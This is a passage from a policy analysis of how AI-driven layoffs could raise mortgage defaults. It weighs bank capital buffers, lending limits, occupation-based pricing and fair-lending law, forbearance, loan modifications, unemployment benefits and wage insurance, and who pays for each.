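Meanwhile, both countries have been easing capital rules. In July, the Bank of England proposed changes that would lower the leverage ratio large banks must maintain by about 0.2 percentage points. In November, Financial News' *Bank of England's FPC plans lower bank capital floors* (2026) reported that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee would keep its 13% benchmark for major banks' capital. TMTPost's *英国央行释放千亿英镑放贷能力，警示资本要求再降将危及金融稳定* reports that the Bank's measures would free more than £100 billion for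 lending, and that the Bank warned against going further because banks might amplify shocks instead of absorbing them.

US banks' capital fell less in this year's test than in any since the Fed reformed the tests in 2020, according to Campbell's *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (2026). The September vote also finalized the plan to average results over two years, which would dilute the first-year effect of any occupational shock in the main test.

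### Three costs to weigh

Extra capital costs something every year, even if AI causes no job losses. If shareholders expect to earn six percentage points more than the bank pays on its other funding, the $560 million needed under the floor costs the hypothetical bank about $34 million a year. If the bank passed all of this on to its mortgage customers, their interest rate would rise by about 0.08 percentage points, or $25 a month on a $360,000 loan. This is modest for one household, but a lot to charge every borrower for a shock that, in the reverse test earlier, barely threatened the bank through mortgages alone. The data and the exploratory scenario are much easier to justify, since they cost little and would let supervisors see whether more capital was needed. The case for not cutting capital further is also stronger than the case for raising it.

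Tightening rules during a slump can deepen it, because falling lending, house prices and jobs reinforce one another. Provisions that all banks raise at once can do the same. American regulators accepted this in March 2020, when they let banks delay the effect of the new lifetime-loss rule on their capital. Supervisors therefore have reason to make banks build buffers early or not at all, and to prefer buffers that regulators can release. Supervisors who wait for proof of AI defaults will be too late to use some of these tools safely.

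Publishing a scenario could also do harm. If a supervisor named translators as the worst-hit occupation, lenders might demand larger deposits from them or refuse them altogether. Translators with a good income would then struggle to refinance. Most secretaries are women, so a lender that avoided secretaries would mostly be turning women away, which in Britain could be unlawful indirect discrimination.

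Lenders can already look up how exposed each occupation is to AI, so keeping a supervisor's list secret would achieve little. Supervisors can instead limit banks' incentive to offer worse terms to people in exposed occupations. The Bank of England published the results of its climate exercise without naming individual firms' losses, and an AI test could similarly report results by broad occupational group. The design of any capital charge matters more. Raising the risk weight on translators' mortgages would make every such loan more expensive for a bank to hold. A capital add-on that applied only when borrowers in one group of occupations owed more than, say, a quarter of a bank's mortgage debt would leave most lenders free to lend to translators on the same terms as before.

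## What could protect borrowers

Extra capital helps a bank absorb the loss when a translator defaults, but it doesn't prevent the default. Governments and lenders can prevent some defaults by limiting how much people borrow, changing loan terms after a layoff, or replacing part of the lost pay.

### Limits on new loans

British lenders may make no more than 15% of their new mortgage lending at 4.5 times the borrower's income or more. According to the Bank of England, the share was 10.8% over the four quarters to March 2026 and 13.2% in the last quarter. Since 2025 the limit has applied to the market as a whole, and an individual lender can get consent to exceed it. A building society in a city full of software firms could therefore make 30% of its loans at high multiples, as long as other lenders made few enough to keep the market within 15%.

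France limits loan payments to 35% of income in most cases. According to BNP Paribas' *Home loans in France* (2026), fewer than 2% of French home loans were non-performing between mid-2023 and late 2025. The bank credits lending rules based mainly on debt payments. But it also says that the rest of the euro area has a similarly low rate, which weakens the case that the French rules explain France's low rate.

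Canada tests whether borrowers could pay a higher interest rate, usually two percentage points above the one on offer. This also leaves room for a pay cut. The household in the opening section pays $2,275 a month at 6.5% and would pay about $2,770 at 8.5%. If its lender had approved it at the higher payment, its income could fall 18% before the actual payment exceeded the share of income the lender had accepted. The Bank of Canada reports that more than 90% of borrowers who renewed in the past year did so below the rate at which they had qualified, and most coped. An 18% margin would help a programmer who took a modest pay cut, but not one who was out of work.

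### Do limits reduce defaults?

Loan-to-income limits reduce borrowing. Gaffney (2019), in *Mortgage borrowers at the loan-to-income limit*, studied Ireland in 2018, when most loans could not exceed 3.5 times income. About 16% of borrowers had a ratio between 3.45 and 3.5. Judging by the pattern at lower ratios, only 3% would have been in that range without a limit, so the other 13% had probably wanted to borrow more. They made up the difference with bigger deposits, often from gifts, and some existing homeowners bought cheaper homes.

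Gaffney did not measure defaults. The Irish rules also let lenders exceed the limit on a fraction of their loans. Households that got these exceptions earned about €10,000 a year more than those held at the limit. If lenders elsewhere choose in the same way, the exceptions will go to the well-paid borrowers whose jobs AI is most likely to affect.

The evidence on defaults comes mostly from models. *Micro-Assessment of Macroprudential Borrower-Based Measures in Lithuania* (Dirma and Karmelavičius, 2023) concludes that Lithuania's limits contain mortgage risk well. In its simulations, limits on debt payments mainly reduce the probability of default, while loan-to-value limits mainly reduce the loss given default. The paper estimates that today's limits would have cut Lithuanian banks' mortgage losses in the 2008 crisis by at least 83%. However, that crisis followed a lending boom, which such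 limits are designed to restrain, whereas an AI shock could hit borrowers whose loans were well within the rules.

Data from Romania suggest that the level of a limit matters. Nier, Popa and colleagues (2019), in *Debt Service and Default*, found that the chance of default rose with the DSR only above a threshold. A cap set well below that threshold would keep people from buying homes without preventing many defaults. Van Bekkum and colleagues (2024), in *The real effects of borrower-based macroprudential policy*, still called the empirical evidence on such limits scant.

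Limits protect only new borrowers. If a tenth of mortgage debt turned over each year, a stricter limit introduced in January 2027 would cover 19% of the debt by January 2029. By then, half the job cuts in the earlier financial analyst example would have happened. The British limit also excludes people who remortgage without changing the amount they owe.

Every limit also relies on the borrower's income at the time of the loan. The product manager in Citrini's story earned $180,000 and could have borrowed $720,000 at four times income, a multiple that British rules do not restrict. The same loan would be 16 times the $45,000 the manager later earned driving for Uber. Supervisors could make the limits more cautious without singling out any occupation. For example, lenders might count only half of a borrower's share awards, or only one salary when both partners work for the same employer.

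### Lending by occupation

Lenders already lend more freely to people in some professions, a practice that an AI shock would make dangerous. Several British lenders have offered "professional mortgages", which let accountants and solicitors borrow more relative to their income than other borrowers can. American banks offer doctors mortgages with small down payments.

A lender worried about AI could do the reverse and charge exposed borrowers more. In the severe case for financial analysts, 12% lose their jobs. If a quarter of those default and the bank loses 20% of what they owe, it loses 0.6% of the money it has lent to analysts. A lender certain that this would happen next year would need to charge an extra $180 a month on a $360,000 loan to break even. One that put the chance at one in ten would need $18, and nobody can say which is closer to the right price.

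The lender could ask for a larger deposit instead. If the home's price falls 30% and selling costs take 10% of the sale price, the bank recovers 63% of the original price. It loses 21% of the loan if the buyer put down 20%, but 3% if the buyer put down 35%. On a $450,000 home, the larger deposit would take another $67,500, which many younger buyers could not raise.

Most American lenders have little reason to price mortgages by occupation. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac set their charges by credit score, loan-to-value ratio and other features of the loan, but not by occupation, so a lender can sell them a translator's mortgage and pass on the risk without paying extra. Occupational pricing would probably appear first in the large loans that banks keep.

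Charging borrowers more because of their occupation is unfair to most of those who pay. If 12 of every 100 analysts lose their jobs, the other 88 pay more for a loss they never cause. Insurers also charge by group, but they have years of claims data showing that the groups differ. No lender has comparable data on defaults caused by AI.

The law gives some protection, though less in the United States than a year ago. Occupation is not a protected characteristic under American credit law, so a borrower would have to show that the policy discriminated by sex, race or another protected trait. For decades, the rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act allowed a claim of disparate impact against a policy that looked neutral but harmed a protected group more than others without adequate justification. A lender that refused secretaries, most of whom are women, could have faced such a claim. The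 Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) removed disparate impact from the rules on 21 July, though deliberate discrimination is still illegal.

Two lawsuits seek to overturn the change. *Fair housing groups file lawsuit arguing a federal rule change removes protections* (Casey, 2026) covers the first, filed in May. The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case, and written arguments will not finish until 12 January 2027, according to Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), a law firm's blog that also predicts the case will reach the Supreme Court. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) announced the second, filed in October by the National Urban League, which is a civil rights group, and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations.

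Mortgage borrowers can also bring disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. The Supreme Court allowed such claims in a 5–4 ruling in 2015, as Consumer Finance Monitor's *HUD Proposes to Remove Its Fair Housing Act Disparate Impact Rule* (2026) explains. HUD (2026), the federal housing department, proposed in January to drop its own rules on these claims and leave the matter to the courts, but that would not undo the ruling. A bank that refused to lend to secretaries could therefore still face a suit, and it would have to justify the policy with exposure scores that do not measure jobs lost. In Britain, it would have to show that the policy was a proportionate way to pursue a legitimate aim.

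Refusing loans could also bring about the losses that lenders fear. If people in exposed jobs make up 30% of a city's buyers and can borrow 20% less, the total that buyers can borrow falls by 6%. House prices would probably fall somewhat, which would raise the loss given default on every mortgage in the city. Each lender has a reason to lend less, but together they lower the value of the homes that secure their existing loans. A British translator whose fixed-rate deal ended might also be unable to switch lenders, and could miss payments at a higher rate while still fully employed.

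### Pausing payments

Forbearance lets a borrower stop or reduce payments for a while and make them up later. The largest trial came in 2020, when Congress allowed Americans with federally backed mortgages to pause payments, eventually for up to 18 months. Borrowers only had to state that the pandemic had caused them hardship. The Mortgage Bankers Association put the peak at about 8.5% of American mortgages, or more than four million loans, in June 2020. In Britain, about one mortgage in six had a payment holiday.

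By the end of 2021, only about 1.4% of American mortgages were still in forbearance. Roughly a fifth of borrowers who had left the forbearance programme had made every payment while in it, and many others moved their missed payments to the end of the loan. About one in six left with missed payments and no plan to repay them. Yet there were fewer foreclosures in 2022 than in 2019.

However, conditions were unusually favorable. Most people went back to similar jobs, the government sent out large payments, and house prices rose about 40% in two years, so almost anyone who could not resume paying could sell at a profit. All of these conditions might be absent in an AI shock.

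The web developer and nurse pay $3,800 a month on their mortgage. If the developer is out of work for two years, the household first misses a payment in month 8. A 12-month pause in payments from the start of the layoff postpones that to month 18, and an 18-month pause postpones it to month 22. Even with the longer pause, they miss a third payment in month 24, just before the developer starts work again. If the new job paid 75% of the old one, they could then cover their normal bills, so a few more months of forbearance would have prevented the default.

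Payment pauses also slow the second-round effects. If a thousand laid-off programmers in Seattle can wait to sell, their homes reach the market over two years rather than in a few months.

When a loan belongs to investors, a servicer collects the payments and passes them on. During a payment pause, American servicers usually have to keep paying the investors even though the borrower has paid nothing. Suppose a servicer handles $50 billion of loans with monthly payments of about 0.5% of the balance. If 9% of borrowers pause, it needs $22.5 million a month, or $90 million over four months, plus money for those borrowers' property taxes and insurance. Many servicers are not banks and have no deposits to draw on.

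When borrowers miss mortgage payments, servicers often have to advance the money to investors. In April 2020 the regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac capped these advances at four months of payments, and Ginnie Mae, which guarantees securities backed by government-insured loans, offered servicers emergency funding. Interest rates then fell to record lows, and many borrowers refinanced, which brought servicers large fees and extra cash. If AI kept the economy growing and interest rates stayed high, that refinancing would not happen, and servicers would find the advances harder to fund.

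### Cutting payments or cutting debt

After the 2008 crisis, American officials argued over whether to reduce struggling borrowers' monthly payments or the amount they owed. The main federal scheme, the Home Affordable Modification Program (HAMP), sometimes did both. Ganong and Noel used two of HAMP's rules to separate the effects of each in *Liquidity vs. Wealth in Household Debt Obligations* (2018).

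The first rule concerned borrowers who owed more than their homes were worth. All of them got the same payment cuts for five years, but some also had debt forgiven, $67,000 on average. Loan servicers used a standard formula to decide who got forgiveness, and the chance of getting it jumped by 41 percentage points at a cut-off in the formula. Borrowers just on either side of the cut-off were otherwise alike. Those on the favoured side had $30,000 more debt forgiven on average but defaulted just as often. Even on the most favourable reading of the data, the government spent $556,000 for each foreclosure that debt forgiveness prevented.

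The second rule decided who could enter HAMP. Borrowers just below the cut-off were ineligible, and many got private modifications that cut their payments by an extra 18 percentage points. Lenders financed this mainly by lengthening the loans, so the total debt was worth about the same to them. Default rates fell from 32% to 26%.

Ganong and Noel estimate that better-designed mortgage modifications could have prevented 240,000 defaults at no extra cost to lenders or taxpayers. This fits the evidence that people default more because they lack cash than because they have negative equity.

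Cutting debt might still work if the cut were large enough to let borrowers sell their homes. Borrowers in the first experiment still owed slightly more than their homes were worth after the forgiveness, so they could not sell without a loss. The ability to sell matters most to someone whose old salary is gone for good.

### When the pay does not come back

A pause does not help much if the developer's new job pays 40% less. When the pause ends, the couple are still $900 short each month and also owe the payments they skipped. They need a permanently smaller payment. The table shows four ways to get one on a balance of $600,000, starting from a 30-year loan at 6.5%.

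| Change to the loan | Monthly payment | Covers the $900 gap? | Cost to the lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interest only | $3,250 | No | None, if the couple repay the debt later |
| 40-year term | $3,510 | No | None, but the debt lasts longer |
| 40-year term at 5% | $2,890 | Just | About $106,000 in today's money, if market rates stay at 6.5% |
| Set aside $150,000 without interest | $2,840 | Yes | $9,750 a year |

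Lengthening the loan worked well after 2008 but does little here, because at a 6.5% rate most of an early payment is interest. It would also leave a 50-year-old analyst with a new 40-year loan making payments until age 90. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *How not to help distressed mortgage borrowers* points out that average borrowers with private modifications face a big jump in payments 20 years later.

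The last option resembles the split mortgages that Irish banks used after the 2008 crash. The borrower pays normally on the part of the loan they can afford, and the lender sets the rest aside and reviews it later. This suits an AI shock because nobody knows whether a displaced worker's pay will recover. If the developer finds a better job in the third year, the couple can start paying on the full balance again.

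Lenders will compare these costs with the cost of foreclosure. If prices have fallen 15%, the bank loses about $64,500 by foreclosing on the couple's home. The rate cut would cost it more than that, but losing six years of interest on the part set aside would cost it less. If prices have fallen 30%, the bank loses about $159,000 by foreclosing, and either change would cost it less. Banks therefore have the strongest reason to offer permanent relief where prices have fallen most.

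Some households would do best to sell. The earlier household with a $380,000 home and a $360,000 mortgage would still owe $18,000 after selling costs. If the lender forgave that debt, the household could sell and move somewhere with more work. Foreclosed homes in Massachusetts sold for 27% less than similar ones. Even at half that discount, this lender would lose about $64,000 by foreclosing, much more than by forgiving the $18,000. If many households sold at once, though, prices would fall further.

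### Unemployment benefits

Replacing borrowers' lost income addresses the problem earlier than changing their loans does. Hsu, Matsa and Melzer (2014), in *Positive Externalities of Social Insurance*, tested whether unemployment benefits prevent mortgage defaults. American states set their own benefits and changed them at different times between 1991 and 2011. Hsu and colleagues compared laid-off homeowners with those who kept their jobs as each state's maximum benefit rose or fell.

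Raising the maximum unemployment benefit by $3,600 cut the share of laid-off homeowners behind on their mortgages by 0.9 percentage points, or about 15% of the increase that layoffs caused. The effect was largest among people with few savings. It appeared even among those who owed more than 120% of their home's value, but not among people who kept their jobs. Hsu and colleagues used a similar comparison to estimate that the federal benefit extensions after 2008 prevented about 1.4 million foreclosures.

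The figure is more than 1.3 million in the published version of the study, according to the American Economic Association's *Home security* (2018). That would be two-thirds more than HAMP and the main federal refinancing scheme prevented together, although lawmakers did not design the benefits as housing policy.

Kessler (2019), in *Does Unemployment Insurance Stabilize the Housing Market?*, disputes this. Many states tie their maximum benefit by law to the average local wage, so a strong local economy raises benefits and also makes it easier for laid-off people to keep paying their mortgages. When Kessler allowed for this, the estimated effect shrank by nearly 65% for ordinary benefits and 42% for the federal extensions, and neither was statistically distinguishable from zero. If the number of foreclosures prevented also shrank by 42%, it would be about 750,000, which is still a large number,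 but a much smaller effect can no longer be ruled out.

The pandemic provides separate evidence on other kinds of debt. *Unemployment Insurance as a Financial Stabilizer* (Flamang and Kancherla, 2022) found that the link between local unemployment and missed payments weakened by 50% for car loans and 66% for credit cards while expanded benefits were in place. In 2021, 26 states ended the extra benefits early, and the link strengthened again by about as much. Flamang and Kancherla attribute nearly all of the change to the benefits. But the weekly supplement of up to $600 gave many low-paid workers more than their old wages, which ordinary benefits never do.

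Ordinary unemployment benefits protect professionals far less. States typically replace about half of previous pay, up to a cap. California's cap was $450 a week from 2005 until at least 2025. For someone who had earned $150,000 a year, that replaces 16% of pay, and the $1,950 a month would cover about half of the web developer and nurse's mortgage payment. Benefits also vary widely between states. In 2011, a laid-off worker could collect at most $28,000 in regular benefits in Massachusetts and $6,000 in Mississippi.

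Raising the cap on unemployment benefits would direct more money to people who had been well paid, which many voters would dislike. It could also encourage borrowing. In a model by Arslan, Degerli and colleagues, households with more generous unemployment insurance save less and take on larger mortgages, and banks hold more loans with high loan-to-income ratios, which makes recessions deeper. Hsu and colleagues found that lenders charged slightly less for mortgages in states with more generous benefits. A temporary increase after layoffs begin would avoid most of this problem, unless borrowers and lenders came to expect it.

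### Wage insurance and payment insurance

Unemployment benefits stop when someone takes a new job, however badly it pays. Wage insurance can then pay part of the difference between the old wage and the new one. The United States ran a small version for workers who had lost jobs to foreign competition. It paid half the difference, up to $10,000 over two years, to people aged 50 or over whose new job paid no more than $50,000 a year.

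The developer's take-home pay has fallen by $2,600 a month, so wage insurance that replaced half the loss would pay $1,300, more than the couple's $900 gap. But payments would reach the $10,000 cap in under eight months, and the developer might earn too much or be too young to qualify. Without the cap, the government would pay each such worker $15,600 a year. If payments stopped after two years and the developer's pay had not recovered, the couple would be short again, although they would have had time to sell or restructure the loan.

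Private insurance can also cover mortgage payments after a layoff, usually for up to a year. The mortgage insurance common in the United States and Canada instead protects the lender, though the borrower pays for it. Payment protection insurance has a bad reputation in Britain, where banks sold it to many people who could never have claimed and later paid about £38 billion in compensation.

Private job-loss cover is also a poor match for an AI shock. If 2% of policyholders lose their jobs in a normal year and each claims twelve payments of $2,275, a policy costs the insurer $546 a year on average. If 12% lose their jobs, it costs $3,276. If analysts' claims rise sixfold, premiums from other analysts cannot cover them. The people most worried about AI would be the most eager to buy, and insurers typically refuse claims for layoffs the customer already knew about when buying the policy. Private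 cover would therefore probably become expensive or disappear just as demand for it grew.

### Who pays

Each measure reduces the damage at a different point and sends the bill to someone else.

| Measure | Where it breaks the chain | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| Lending limits | Default, by keeping payments low relative to income | Buyers who have to borrow less |
| Pricing or refusing loans by job | Bank losses, by moving the risk off the bank's books | People in exposed jobs, including most who never default |
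| Forbearance | Default and forced sales, for a time | Lenders or servicers, then borrowers who repay later |
| Lower payments for good, or forgiveness to allow a sale | Default after a lasting pay cut | Lenders or the owners of the loans |
| Unemployment benefits and wage insurance | Household income | Employers and taxpayers |
| Payment insurance | Default, by making the payments | Policyholders, and insurers if claims surge |

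When the state replaces lost income, some of the money goes to the owners of the mortgages. Hsu and colleagues estimate that the extra benefits after 2008 cost $250 billion and saved Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac and the other mortgage agencies $46 billion in losses. The federal government backed those agencies, so taxpayers got nearly a fifth of the money back. In Britain, where banks keep their loans, most of the saving would go to the banks' shareholders.

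Supporting borrowers is also an expensive way to protect a bank. At the hypothetical bank with $40 billion of mortgages, a 12% layoff rate among exposed borrowers led to $72 million of extra losses. The people laid off owed $1.44 billion. Making all their mortgage payments for a year would cost the government about $109 million at an interest rate of 6.5%. That is more than the bank stood to lose, because most of those borrowers would have kept paying without help. The case for such support therefore depends on its benefits to the households, their neighbours' house prices and the shops where they spend.

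Governments could limit the transfer by making lenders contribute. For example, the state might pay half of a laid-off borrower's mortgage for a year if the lender agreed to defer the other half without charging interest. Banks that expected to share the cost would also have more reason to be careful when lending to people whose jobs were at risk.

Britain's Support for Mortgage Interest scheme pays interest on up to £200,000 of a mortgage for people on certain benefits, and treats the payments as a loan secured on the home. The state gets its money back when the home is sold, but only after the mortgage lender has been repaid, so if prices fall far enough, the taxpayer loses money before the bank does. Many laid-off professionals would not qualify at first, because savings above £16,000 rule out Universal Credit, the main benefit.
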